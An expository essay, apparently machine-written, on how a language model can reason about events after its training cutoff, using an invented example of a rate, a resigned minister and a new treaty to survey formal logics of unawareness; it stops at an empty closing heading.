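# How an AI system should reason about what happened after its training cutoff

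## Training cutoffs and two kinds of ignorance

A large language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, choosing a likely continuation at each step. Developers train it on a very large body of writing collected up to some date, called the training cutoff. The training data contain nothing, or almost nothing, from after that date. People then use the model for months or years, during which interest rates move, ministers resign and governments sign new agreements. Anything that happens after the training cutoff is a post-cutoff event, and a model asked about one has to answer from ignorance. There is more than one kind of ignorance, and an answer that suits one kind can be quite wrong for another.

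### How a model gets its knowledge

Training has two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word of a document from the words before it, according to the *Glossary* from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Predicting well takes some knowledge of the world. For example, a model cannot reliably finish "The capital of Mongolia is" unless it has stored something about Mongolia. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial for lay readers, treats this factual recall as a by-product of learning to predict text. This knowledge is stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In the second stage, post-training, developers adjust the same weights again to turn the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. One common method has people rank alternative answers and trains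 the model to give the kind they prefer.

The training text comes from many places. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic (2026) lists publicly available internet material, public and private datasets, synthetic data from other models, and possibly some data from users who sent feedback or agreed to its use in training.

Developers have to stop collecting text some time before they release a model, because cleaning the text, training and safety testing all take time. The stated cutoff is the cutoff date that a developer publishes or writes into the model's instructions. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), which contains the standing instructions for Claude Opus 5, gives a stated cutoff of the end of May 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report on the same model, is dated 24 July. The stated cutoff was therefore nearly eight weeks old at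 about the time of the model's release, and a little over six months old by 5 December.

A single cutoff date makes the boundary of a model's knowledge look sharper than it is. Anthropic gave two dates for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in its developer documentation. The training data ran through July 2025, but the model's knowledge was most extensive and reliable only through January 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* gives a cutoff of March 2026 for the model of that name, but says users may find that its knowledge stops at January 2025 in some domains. Part of the reason is probably that people keep writing about an event for years, so any collection of text contains relatively little about the last few months it covers.

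A model can also know about some events after its stated cutoff. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn researchers to treat that date as a guideline, not a guarantee. Some developers base it only on the pretraining data, and the user preference data they gather later can contain small amounts of newer information. For reasons like this, researchers also test models on dated facts. The date up to which a model shows knowledge in those tests is its effective cutoff.

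### Why the gap grows

Once a developer releases a model, its weights normally stay the same. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, a news article in Transformer, telling a model that it did a good job doesn't change its weights. The article describes this as an advantage for now, because malicious users could otherwise teach a model to be racist, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget some of its original training. Paleka and colleagues find that the vast majority of providers release a new version when they change the weights. A model's weights therefore can't contain information from after its release date.

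Developers could in principle keep a model's weights up to date, but *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is hard. Pretraining again on an enlarged dataset works, but it costs too much to do often. Repeated smaller updates to the existing weights tend to cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the model gets much worse at what it could do before. It is not yet settled whether developers can add even single facts one after another. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports experiments that wrote invented facts into the weights of Qwen3, a family of openly available models, and tracked each fact through twenty to one hundred later additions. A model trained on a bare statement of a fact could recite it but was much worse at using it. Training on many varied restatements narrowed that gap from 27.4 points to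 5.4.

A model's weights usually stay fixed after release, but there are exceptions. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has described a system that turns billions of tokens (words or parts of words) of user interaction into a training signal and can produce a new version of its coding model every five hours. This signal reflects how users responded to the model's work, so it can improve a coding assistant, but there is little reason to expect it to teach the model who won an election.

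A model's weights are fixed after training, so the gap between its training cutoff and the moment of use grows every day. Old models also stay available alongside new ones. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists both Claude Fable 5, with data up to January 2026, and Claude Opus 3, with data up to August 2023. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, it was a little over four months behind, and Opus 3 was two years and nine months behind. Nothing in the weights records the size of this gap. A statement such as "the bank's rate is 3 per cent" can be true when a model comes out and false six months later, even though the model hasn't changed.

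### What can reach the model later

A model can still receive newer information through its context window, the text it can refer to while it writes. Anthropic likens the context window to a working memory and distinguishes it from the data the model trained on. Post-cutoff facts enter the context window in three main ways.

One is the system prompt, text that the developer places before the conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes its use in the company's own web, desktop and mobile apps, where it supplies current product information, among other things. Developers who connect their own software to Claude do not get this text, so the same model may be given today's date in one product and no date in another. The prompt for Claude Opus 5 has a slot for the current date and a notice that Anthropic suspended access to two of its models on 12 June 2026, twelve days after the stated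 cutoff, because of US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Anthropic states in the prompt that the model knows of these events only from the notice and should confirm them if asked. It also instructs the model to neither confirm nor deny other claims about events after May 2026 that the model cannot check.

Newer information can also come from users, who may paste in an article or mention something that happened last week. The remaining source is a search tool. The model writes a query, other software runs it, and the results go into the context window. Some products also keep notes from earlier conversations, which the software adds to the window as text.

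None of this changes the weights. According to MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*, what a model picks up in one conversation is gone before the next. Behrouz and colleagues compare this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but can't form new ones. On that comparison, a system prompt with today's date in it is like a note the patient finds each morning, which helps only with what someone wrote on it.

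### Three questions in December

The following example is invented, including all names and events. A model's knowledge ends in June 2026, and people are using it on 5 December 2026. Its system prompt gives today's date and says nothing about events since June. A user asks:

- (a) What is the central bank's current interest rate?
- (b) Is Orla Venn still finance minister? (She resigned in October, a possibility that the model has never considered.)
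- (c) What do you think of the Halden accord? (Six governments signed it in September, agreeing to share the ships that repair undersea cables.)

The model has no record of the right answer to any of the three, but it lacks something different in each case.

The model is uncertain about the interest rate. Uncertainty means having a possibility in mind without knowing whether it is true. The training text covered the bank, its 3 per cent rate in June and its habit of moving the rate in quarter-point steps. Suppose the bank has met four times since, and each time has raised or lowered the rate by one step or left it unchanged. The current rate is then one of nine figures between 2 and 4 per cent. The model can list all nine, add that figures near 3 are more likely than those at the ends, and identify the current rate as the one piece of information it lacks.

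With the minister, the model may not get that far. Its training data includes a great many texts in which Venn is finance minister and none in which she steps down. The model has the concepts to describe her resignation and could explain why ministers resign, but the possibility doesn't affect its answer, so it says "yes, she is" just as it would have in June. Her resignation is an unconsidered possibility, one that the model could express in concepts it has but does not take into account.

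The wording of a question can change this. The word "still" hints that Venn might have left office, and a model that notices the hint becomes uncertain about her, much as it is about the interest rate. If the user had instead asked for a draft letter to the finance minister, there would have been no hint, and the model would have addressed the letter to the wrong person.

The Halden accord is an unnamed entity, meaning a person, thing or kind of thing for which the model has neither name nor concept. The model could not have worked it out from what people knew in June. The user's question now supplies the name, which suggests that it is probably an agreement, perhaps named after a place. The model still doesn't know who signed it or what they agreed, and it cannot list a few candidates as it could with the nine rates. It also cannot tell from memory whether the accord exists, because a name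 that the user had made up or misremembered would look the same. This case is fairly easy because the model already knows what an agreement is. Some unnamed entities, such as a new type of financial contract, belong to a kind that did not exist before the cutoff, so the model lacks the general concept as well.

Logicians and economists use the term "unawareness" for not having a possibility in mind at all, so that one considers neither it nor its negation, and they have given the term formal definitions. It has been used both for cases like the minister and for cases like the accord. In his survey *Unawareness*, Schipper (2014) begins with a sense that sounds strict, a lack of conception as opposed to a lack of information. But he also takes "aware" to mean "generally taking into account" or "paying attention to", and a person can fail to pay attention to something they fully understand.

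Schipper's main example contains both kinds of ignorance. A firm's shares are worth $100 each. Only the owner is aware of a possible lawsuit that would take $20 off each share. Only the potential buyer is aware of a possible innovation, a novel use of the firm's product, that would add $20. Anyone who buys companies knows what a lawsuit is, so the buyer's ignorance resembles the model's ignorance about the minister. The owner may have no concept of the novel use, which is closer to the model's ignorance about the accord. Schipper represents the two gaps in the same way, and the difference may well not matter for working out whether the owner and the buyer would trade.

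It does matter for a language model, because the two gaps need different remedies. An unconsidered possibility first needs a reminder, which the model can supply itself. Before it names an office-holder, a price or a record, it can consider what commonly happens to such things in five months. That is enough to raise the possibility of a resignation, although only new information will settle whether Venn resigned. For an unnamed entity, the model can only infer in this way that there are probably some new agreements. Their names and contents have to come from outside.

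In the example, the user names the accord, so the model can search for it. The task is harder if another user asks how countries share cable-repair ships and never mentions the accord. The model could then find it only through a broad search for recent news on the subject, which it would have to run without knowing there was anything to find. The interest rate is much easier to handle, because the model can look it up once or, if it can't, give the June figure with its date.

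A model can respond to questions about events after its cutoff in three ways, which should be judged separately. Confident denial is asserting that an event did not happen because the model has no record of it ("there is no Halden accord"). Deployed models have done this with real events. Calibrated humility is expressing as much confidence as the evidence supports, without denying what may be true or disclaiming what the model knows. Searching is looking up the answer before responding, which takes time and money and requires a search tool.

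## What it means to be unaware of something

Many economists and logicians tried, without success, to describe unawareness with their standard framework for uncertainty. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) proved in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* that, under a few assumptions that each look harmless, an agent in that framework cannot be unaware of anything. There are ways to avoid this result, and they make it possible to distinguish a language model that is not considering the Halden accord at all from one that wrongly believes there is no such accord.

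### Knowledge in the standard framework

A state is a complete description of everything that matters to the problem at hand, and the state space, written Ω, is the set of all states. An event is a set of states. For example, the event that it is raining is the set of states in which it rains. For every state, the framework specifies which states the agent would consider possible if that state were the true one. The agent knows an event E if E holds in all the states it considers possible. K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows E, and ¬E is the set of states in which E does not hold. K(E) is itself an event, so the agent can know, or fail to know, that it knows E.

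In question (a), each of the nine possible interest rates is a state, and the model considers all nine possible whichever is true. It knows that the rate is at least 2 per cent, because that holds in all nine. It doesn't know that the rate is above 3 per cent, because that holds in only four. It doesn't know this in any of the nine states, so it also knows that it doesn't know. Economists usually assume that whenever agents don't know something, they know that they don't know it. They call this assumption negative introspection and write it as ¬K(E) ⊆ K¬K(E), where ⊆ means that the second event holds whenever the first does.

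The state-space framework cannot represent a model that is unaware of the accord while the user knows about it. If the state space describes the accord, it contains states in which six governments signed it and states in which they did not. A model that considers both kinds of state possible is uncertain and knows that it is, while a model that considers only one kind possible is certain. If the state space leaves the accord out, nobody in the framework can know about it, including the user who asks.

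### Defining awareness through knowledge

Modica and Rustichini tried to add the missing case, unawareness, in *Awareness and Partitional Informational Structures* (1994) and explained the idea again in *Unawareness and partitional information structures* (1999). A person may be certain whether it is raining, or may be consciously uncertain, knowing that they don't know. A person who is unaware doesn't know, doesn't know that they don't know, and so on without end. Under Modica and Rustichini's definition, an agent is aware of E if it knows E or knows that it doesn't know E, and is unaware of E otherwise.

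The definition is useless if negative introspection holds, because the agent is then aware of every event. If the agent knows an event E, it is aware of E by the first half of the definition. If it doesn't know E, then by negative introspection it knows that it doesn't, so it is aware of E by the second half.

Several economists gave up negative introspection and kept the rest of the framework. Dekel and colleagues show what goes wrong with a story about Sherlock Holmes's assistant, Watson. The dog barks if a man breaks into the house, the cat howls if a dog breaks in, and the house is quiet if nobody breaks in. Watson draws the right conclusion from either noise, but he doesn't treat silence as a clue, so on a quiet night he still considers all three states possible. He doesn't know that a man has broken in. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know it, because in one of the states he considers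 possible, the dog barks and he does know. So far this looks like unawareness of the burglar.

Watson is unaware of the burglar only on quiet nights, so the event "Watson is unaware of the burglar" is the same set of states as "the night is quiet". He infers nothing from silence, so he never knows that the night is quiet. "Watson does not know that the night is quiet" therefore holds in every state, and he knows whatever holds in every state. Since he knows that he doesn't know the night is quiet, he is aware of that event. This makes him unaware of the burglar and yet aware of his own unawareness of the burglar, which makes no sense. Watson can reasonably suspect that he is missing something, but he can't have in mind exactly what it is.

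### The impossibility proof

Dekel and colleagues wanted a result that did not depend on a particular definition of unawareness. They write U(E) for the set of states in which the agent is unaware of E, and they let U be any operator that meets three conditions. A fourth condition concerns knowledge.

- **Plausibility:** U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) and U(E) ⊆ ¬K¬K(E). An agent that is unaware of E doesn't know E, and doesn't know that it doesn't know E.
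- **KU introspection:** K(U(E)) = ∅, where ∅ is the empty set. There is no state in which the agent knows that it is unaware of E in particular.
- **AU introspection:** U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). An agent that is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.
- **Necessitation:** K(Ω) = Ω. The agent always knows the tautology, meaning the event that holds in every state.

The proof takes four lines.

1. U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)), by AU introspection.
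2. U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)), by the second half of plausibility, with the event U(E) in the place of E.
3. K(U(E)) is empty, by KU introspection, so ¬K(U(E)) is the whole of Ω. The right-hand side of line 2 is therefore ¬K(Ω).
4. K(Ω) is the whole of Ω, by necessitation, so ¬K(Ω) is empty.

So U(E) is a subset of the empty set and must be empty. For any E, there is no state in which the agent is unaware of E.

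To apply the argument to question (c), suppose that the model is unaware of the accord before the user mentions it. Then it is also unaware of this unawareness, and by plausibility it doesn't know that it doesn't know that it is unaware of the accord. But no agent can know that it is unaware of the accord, so the statement "the model does not know that it is unaware of the accord" is true in every state. The model knows whatever is true in every state, so it would have to both know this statement and not know it.

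### Which premise to give up

KU introspection is hard to deny. A model can know that there are agreements it has never heard of (though representing this knowledge requires a richer logic), but it can't know that the Halden accord is one of them, because it would then have the accord in mind and no longer be unaware of it. The reasoning behind AU introspection is similar, since a model that isn't considering the accord isn't considering its own attitude to it either.

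The first half of plausibility is also safe, because a model can't know that six governments signed an accord it has never considered. The proof uses only the second half, which is less safe. In *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, Holliday (2024) argues that the second half relies on confusing events with sentences. The sentence "the model does not know that it is unaware of the Halden accord" mentions the accord. The corresponding event is a set of states, and since the sentence is true in every state, that set is Ω. "It is raining or it is not raining" corresponds to the same set, so a model can know Ω through the sentence about rain without ever thinking of the accord. Holliday compares this to how a student can be aware of a number without having thought of a second number from which it could be calculated. He shows that unawareness becomes possible again if plausibility's second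 half applies only to events that the agent could in principle know.

Other researchers have blamed necessitation. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that any agent who is really unaware of something violates necessitation, so it can't be used as a premise against the standard framework. This is convincing if we think of knowledge as knowledge of sentences. "Either six governments have signed the Halden accord or they have not" is a tautology, but it would be strange to say that a model knew it in June, before the accord existed. Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, gives two reasons why someone might not know a tautology. It may be too complicated, like a theorem mathematicians haven't found yet, or it may contain concepts the person lacks.

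Anyone who gives up necessitation also has to restrict monotonicity, the assumption that an agent who knows E also knows everything that E implies. Dekel and colleagues get a second negative result when they replace necessitation with monotonicity. The first three lines of the proof still show that an agent unaware of even one event fails to know Ω. Every event implies Ω, so by monotonicity an agent that fails to know Ω can't know any event. A language model unaware of one treaty would then know nothing. One option is to apply monotonicity only to implications that the agent is aware of.

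Dekel and colleagues attribute the problem to two assumptions in the standard framework. The first is that every state is a real possibility, not just part of how an agent pictures the world. The second is that whether an agent knows a fact depends only on the set of states in which the fact is true, not on its wording. The best-known alternatives each drop one of these assumptions.

Fritz and Lederman dispute that the standard framework has failed. In *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016), they argue that the proof does not establish its conclusion. They distinguish three notions of awareness and find no reason why standard state spaces could not represent two of them. According to Holliday, they avoid the result by requiring the conditions on unawareness to hold only in some distinguished set of states, not in all of Ω. They may well be right about the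 mathematics, but "unaware" still needs a definite meaning when applied to a language model, and the two alternatives are more helpful for that.

### Awareness as a list of sentences

The computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern published one alternative in 1988, ten years before the proof. Their awareness structures add to the standard framework a list of the sentences each agent is aware of in each state. An agent implicitly knows a sentence if it is true in all the states the agent considers possible, and explicitly knows the sentence if it is also on the agent's list.

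This avoids the impossibility result because the list contains sentences rather than sets of states. The list can include "It is raining or it is not raining" but omit "the Halden accord exists or it does not", although both are true in every state.

Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, illustrate implicit and explicit knowledge with a woman reading a cookbook. She knows the colour of her phone, but it isn't on her mind, so the knowledge is implicit. It becomes explicit as soon as someone asks. They contrast her with a person who meets a previously unknown cousin. Before the meeting, the cousin's existence was not implicit knowledge, because the person did not have the information in any form.

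Questions (b) and (c) differ in the same way. What a model knows about ministers leaving office is like the colour of the phone, and the accord is like the cousin.

Fagin and Halpern put no limits on what the lists may contain. Most later work requires an agent to be aware of a complex sentence exactly when it is aware of all the basic sentences in it, and to know what it is aware of. Under these conditions, the following axioms hold, where K means explicit knowledge and A means awareness.

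| Axiom | In symbols | Applied to the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge requires awareness | K(p) → A(p) | A model that knows of the signing is aware of it |
| Symmetry | A(p) ↔ A(¬p) | Whoever can consider that the accord exists can consider that it doesn't |
| Conjunction | A(p and q) ↔ A(p) and A(q) | Being aware of "the accord exists and rates rose" takes awareness of both parts |
| Reflection | A(p) ↔ A(K(p)), and A(p) ↔ A(A(p)) | Whoever can consider the accord can consider whether it knows or is aware of it |
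| Awareness introspection | A(p) → K(A(p)) | A model that is aware of the accord knows that it is |
| Weak negative introspection | ¬K(p) and A(p) → K(¬K(p)) | A model that is aware of the accord but doesn't know whether it exists knows that it doesn't know |

The last axiom repairs negative introspection by restricting it to things the agent is aware of. With this axiom, the definition by Modica and Rustichini becomes a theorem, provided that each agent's possibilities divide the states into separate groups, as they do in most economic applications. The axioms describe an ideally rational agent, and experiments are needed to find out whether real language models know what they don't know.

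The flexibility of the lists is useful for language models. Schipper points out that a list could include a sentence but omit the same sentence with its parts reversed, which might capture how the order of search results affects what people notice. Similarly, a list could contain "Venn has resigned" when the user writes "Is Venn still finance minister?" but not when the user asks for a letter.

Schipper also has two objections. First, it is strange to say that someone implicitly knows something they are unaware of, as if Newton had claimed to know the theory of relativity but to be unaware of it. Second, an awareness structure describes the situation from outside. An agent shown the structure would read the sentences missing from its list and become aware of them.

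Kubono and Tojo think Fagin and Halpern's definition of explicit knowledge is too generous. In their example, two students have to say whether an angle in a diagram is 30 degrees. Both have learned the three facts needed for the proof, but one isn't thinking of the rule about exterior angles, so she can't finish it. Under the definition, she still explicitly knows the answer, because it follows from what she has learned and she is aware of the question. Kubono and Tojo add that an agent can't tell apart two states that differ only in facts it is unaware of, and that it explicitly knows something only if that thing is also true in the extra states it can't rule out as a result. This seems right for language models too. A model may have the premises for a conclusion somewhere in its weights and be able to state the conclusion, but still fail to derive the conclusion from the premises.

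### Richer and poorer state spaces

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004; journal version 2006) takes the other option and replaces the single state space with a family of state spaces. Some spaces are richer than others, meaning that their states describe more facts. Each state in a richer space has a projection in every poorer one, which is the same description with the extra facts erased. Mathematicians call an ordered family of this kind a lattice.

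Question (c) needs only two spaces. The poor space describes only the interest rate and has two states, *high* (above 3 per cent) and *low* (3 per cent or less). The rich space also describes whether six governments have signed the Halden accord, so it has four states: *high-signed*, *high-unsigned*, *low-signed* and *low-unsigned*. Projection removes the accord, so *high-signed* and *high-unsigned* both become *high*, and the other two become *low*.

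The event that the accord is signed consists of *high-signed* and *low-signed*. Its negation consists only of *high-unsigned* and *low-unsigned*, whereas in the standard framework it would include everything outside the event. The poor states *high* and *low* are therefore in neither the event nor its negation. In those states, according to *A Canonical Model for Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2006), the statement about the accord would need a third truth value, besides true and false. The event that the rate is high, by contrast, begins with *high* in the poor space and also includes *high-signed* and *high-unsigned*, since the rate is high in those richer descriptions too.

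Suppose the true state is *high-signed* and nobody has mentioned the accord to the model yet. The model considers two states possible, *high* and *low*, both in the poor space. It doesn't know that the rate is high, because it also considers *low* possible. It lacks this knowledge in both states, so it knows that it doesn't know, as in ordinary uncertainty about the rate.

The model doesn't know that the accord is signed either, because neither of the states it considers possible belongs to that event. But this time it also doesn't know that it doesn't know. "The model does not know that the accord is signed" is a statement about the accord, so it has a truth value only in the rich space, and none of the states the model considers possible are in that space. The same holds at every further level. In general, an agent is aware of an event if all the states it considers possible can express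 that event.

The impossibility proof now fails at its third line. KU introspection still holds, so the model never knows that it is unaware of the accord. But the negation of this impossible event is now only the whole rich space, rather than the whole collection of states. The model doesn't know this negation, because *high* and *low* lie outside the rich space.

When the user asks about the Halden accord, the model moves up to the rich space. The table shows what the model considers possible at each stage and includes a flat denial for comparison.

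| Situation | States the model considers possible | Attitude to the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone mentions the accord | *high*, *low* | Unaware |
| After the user's question | All four rich states | Uncertain |
| After a search confirms the signing | *high-signed*, *low-signed* | Knows |
| If the model denies that the accord exists | *high-unsigned*, *low-unsigned* | Certain, and wrong |

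The model is uncertain about the interest rate throughout. The last row breaks one of Heifetz and colleagues' conditions, that an agent never rules out the true state, so describing it requires a notion of belief that can be false.

The two-space version is a simplification, because a user who mentions only the name gives the model less than the rich space contains. A fuller lattice would add a middle space, whose states describe whether something called the Halden accord exists but not that it concerns cable-repair ships. The user's question would take the model to the middle space, and only a document about the accord would take it to the rich space.

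Schipper reports a proof by Halpern and Rêgo that lists and lattices can describe exactly the same situations, given the two usual limits on the lists and the usual conditions on what agents consider possible. The lattice has the advantage that the poor space is the situation as the agent itself sees it, so one could show that space to the model without revealing anything the model is unaware of.

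Holliday has since proposed a framework between the standard one and the lattice. His framework has a single collection of descriptions, some of which fill in details that others leave open. In one of his examples, a player knows that an opponent can move up or down but is unaware of a third move, middle. The player is aware of some partial descriptions of the game, but of none in which the opponent plays middle. Negation and "or" obey the ordinary laws of logic for events, unlike in the lattice. Holliday also treats awareness as a separate ingredient instead of defining it through knowledge, which matters for denials.

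### How unawareness shows in choices

All of this describes an agent's mind, but an observer can see only what the agent does. In *Preference-Based Unawareness*, Schipper (2011) looks for a test based on choices. He calls an event E null for an agent if changing a plan's outcome in that event never changes how the agent ranks the plan against others. An agent that is certain E is false treats E as null but not its negation, whereas an agent unaware of E treats both as null.

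E and its negation can both be null, even though one of them must be true. The unaware agent judges plans by their outcomes in the states it considers possible, and in the lattice those states belong to neither event.

Suppose a cable company is thinking of leasing a repair ship. Under the small print, the company gets a refund if the Halden accord is in force and pays a surcharge if it is not. Each of four attitudes to the accord leads to a different way of valuing the lease.

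| Attitude | Does the size of the refund matter? | Does the size of the surcharge matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain whether the accord exists | Yes | Yes |
| Certain that it exists | Yes | No |
| Certain that it does not exist | No | Yes |
| Unaware of it | No | No |

A model that answers question (c) with "there is no Halden accord" belongs in the third row, if the answer reflects what it believes. It would advise the company to ignore the refund and bargain over the surcharge. An unaware model would give neither that advice nor the denial. By symmetry, a model that can consider the accord's non-existence can also consider its existence. The user's question has already made the model aware of the accord, and denying that it exists shows false certainty.

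Modica and Rustichini's definition gets this case wrong, as Holliday's argument about overconfidence shows. He imagines an investor who believes he knows that a firm is profitable, when it is in fact fraudulently hiding losses. The investor doesn't know that the firm is profitable, since it isn't, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know, since he thinks he does. The definition therefore counts him as unaware of the firm's profitability, even though he is thinking about it. Likewise, a model that denies the accord doesn't know that there is no accord, and doesn't know that it doesn't know.

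The investor may well be unaware of something else, the sophisticated kind of fraud that the firm is using. If someone mentioned it, he might realise that he had never ruled it out. False certainty about one thing can rest on unawareness of another, and this plausibly explains some denials by language models. A model may deny the accord because it isn't considering that governments have had months since its training cutoff to sign new agreements. A confident "yes" to question (b) may have the same cause. The model is aware of the question of who is finance minister but is wrongly certain of the answer, because it hasn't considered the possibility that Venn resigned in October. If this is right, a reminder that time has passed should make a model less certain in both cases, even if the reminder mentions neither the accord nor a resignation.

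Schipper admits that his test would be hard to carry out. It requires many choices, some made while the agent is aware of an event and others made while it is not, and a person can't become unaware again on request. This is less of a problem with a language model, because its weights stay fixed and each new conversation can start from the same point. His other worry, that offering someone a choice may make them aware, as when a buyer reads the small print before signing, still applies. A model that has read the clause about the Halden accord is no longer unaware of it, so an experimenter would have to leave the accord out of the text and see whether the model's advice allows for such a possibility. For ordinary conversations, the test is mostly useful for thinking about what an answer implies. A model that writes a denial might still go on to search for the accord, which would be a reason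 to doubt that it was certain.

### A model that can write any sentence

One might object that language models can't be unaware of anything, because they give some probability, however small, to every possible sequence of words. A model could have written "six governments have signed the Halden accord" in June purely by luck.

The objection is weak if it is only about producing words, since someone drawing letters out of a bag could produce the same sentence. Holliday suggests that an agent is aware of an event exactly when it is aware of some sentence that it understands and that is true in all and only the states where the event occurs. In June, the words "Halden accord" did not refer to the agreement that six governments would sign in September, so a model that wrote them then would have been making up a name.

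The objection is stronger without the agreement's name. The model understands "government", "agreement", "cable" and "ship", so it could have written and understood "six governments have agreed to share the ships that repair undersea cables". The objection is correct, and it narrows the range of things that a language model has no way to conceive of. That range still includes new kinds of things, as well as particular new things that the model can describe only by their general sort. The sentence about six governments would fit any number of agreements that nobody signed, so being able to write it doesn't amount to having a concept of this one.

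But the objection also assumes that an agent is aware of every thought it could put together from parts it already has. The conjunction axiom relies on the same assumption, which Schipper warns is not entirely harmless. People often have all the parts of an idea but fail to connect them. Kubono and Tojo mention a chess player who knows the rules perfectly but overlooks a checkmate. They set this case aside because they attribute it to limited search rather than to unawareness in their sense. For a language model, the two are hard to distinguish. The model could describe an enormous number of things that might have happened since June, and it would be odd to say it is aware of all of them when it drafts a letter to the finance minister.

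So the objection works, at least for many new events, if "unaware" means having no concept of something, but it fails if "unaware" means not taking something into account. A harder problem is that the theory treats awareness as all or nothing, which Schipper defends on the ground that an agent is either aware of something or not. A language model's probabilities come in degrees, and they measure how likely certain words are to come next, not how likely the model takes a statement to be. If the chance that a model mentions a resignation while drafting the letter is one in ten thousand, the theory does not determine whether the model is aware of the possibility. The model will almost always address the letter to Venn, just as it would if the chance were zero.

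## Knowing that unknown things exist

KU introspection implies that a language model can't know that it is unaware of the Halden accord or any other particular thing. But people often know that there are things they are unaware of. In *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, Halpern and Rêgo give the example of a family doctor who sends a patient to a cancer specialist. The doctor knows that some things she has never come across could help the patient, and that the specialist is aware of them. She can't name any of these things, because to name one she would have to be aware of it.

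The two claims are consistent because "some" can go in two places. Here x stands for anything one might be unaware of, ∃x means "for some x", and K and A stand for knowledge and awareness, as before.

- ∃x K(¬A(x)): for some x, I know that I am unaware of x.
- K(∃x ¬A(x)): I know that, for some x, I am unaware of x.

KU introspection rules out an agent knowing, of any particular event, that it is unaware of that event, but it allows the agent to know that there are some events it is unaware of. The same distinction applies outside questions of awareness. After a lottery draw, a ticket-holder who hasn't heard the result knows that some ticket has won, but she doesn't know which one.

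Halpern and Rêgo also describe an investor and a broker, using Fagin and Halpern's awareness lists. The investor's list has two sentences. One is that the NASDAQ is more likely to rise than to fall tomorrow, and the other is that the broker is aware of something the investor is not. The broker's list includes the sentence that Amazon will announce a huge increase in earnings. Both sentences on the investor's list are true in the only state he considers possible, so he explicitly knows them. He doesn't explicitly know that he is unaware of the Amazon news, because his list contains nothing about Amazon.

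### Quantifying over sentences

In Halpern and Rêgo's logic, x stands for a sentence. They add the phrases "for some sentence" and "for every sentence" to Fagin and Halpern's framework, but these cover only sentences that don't contain such phrases. Otherwise "every sentence is true" would apply to itself, and its truth would depend on itself. The logic is so expressive that no computer program can decide, for every formula, whether it holds in all the situations the logic can describe.

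A more practical problem is that the logic can't describe an agent who is unsure whether it is missing anything, given the usual assumption that agents know what they are aware of. Every state has the same set of sentences, and the agent is aware of the same ones in every state it considers possible. If it is aware of all of them, it can't suspect that it is missing something. If it is unaware of some, it is unaware of them in every state it considers possible, so it can't suspect that it is missing nothing. The logic therefore can't describe a model that doesn't know whether anything has happened since its training cutoff.

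*Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2009) solves this by giving each state its own language. Suppose a model considers two states possible. In the first, nothing new has appeared since June, and the language contains only sentences the model is aware of. In the second, the language also contains sentences about something new. The model is aware of the same sentences in both states, but they make up the whole language only in the first, so the model is unsure whether it is missing anything.

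Halpern and Rêgo allow an agent to consider a state possible even when the language of that state goes beyond what the agent is aware of. They treat the extra vocabulary as labels for concepts the agent doesn't understand, so exchanging two labels makes no difference to what it knows, but the number of labels does matter. A model needs only one label to consider that a user may be aware of something the model is not, but it needs a second to also consider that a lawyer may be aware of something that neither the user nor the model is aware of.

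*A Logic for Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* (Ågotnes and Alechina, 2014) uses no quantifiers. It adds only two kinds of statement: that an agent is aware of everything, and that one agent is aware of everything another is aware of. The doctor's thought becomes "I know that I am not aware of everything the specialist is aware of". The logic can express all of Halpern and Rêgo's motivating examples, and a computer can decide whether any given formula could be true.

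Schipper points out two limitations. The logic has no way to express counts, such as that there is at most one thing the specialist is aware of and the doctor is not. In its original form, it also can't describe an agent who is unsure whether it is aware of everything. Walker fixed the second problem by giving each agent a conjecture about how much everyone is aware of, separate from their actual awareness. The conjecture can be wrong, so an agent may believe it is aware of everything when it isn't. This is arguably an advantage for describing language models, which can wrongly treat their information as up to date.

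### A word heard but not understood

The lattice of richer and poorer state spaces could not express awareness of unawareness until Schipper (2022) added a "domain of discourse" in *Interactive Awareness of Unawareness*, a draft marked as preliminary. This domain is the set of statements that an agent can refer to in a given state. It includes every statement that the state can express, and it may include others that only a richer space can express.

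Schipper illustrates this with the legend that the Inuit have many words for snow. A German hears an Inuit say, "Today we got muruaneq." The German can't picture when this would be true or false, and doesn't know it refers to a kind of soft, deep snow. But he must realise that there is "something". The statement is in his domain of discourse, although his state space can't express it.

The same device works for the Halden accord. The poor space in the earlier example had two states, *high* and *low*, that described only the interest rate. Schipper's method allows two versions of each state, one in which the domain of discourse contains nothing beyond the interest rate and one in which it contains something more. A model that considers both versions possible is unsure whether it is missing anything. If it considers only the versions with something more possible, it knows that it is missing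 something. Either way, it remains unaware of the accord and unaware of being unaware of it, so the axioms from the impossibility proof still hold.

The question "What do you think of the Halden accord?" gives the model more information than the German got, because it includes the familiar word "accord". The question "What do you think of Halden?" would leave the model nearly in his position.

Schipper also shows that being aware of more is different from knowing more. In one of his examples, a person is unaware of two questions. One expert is aware of both questions but can answer neither, and another is aware of only one but can answer it. The person can know that two such experts exist without being aware of either question, and may benefit from consulting both.

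### Whoever now holds the office

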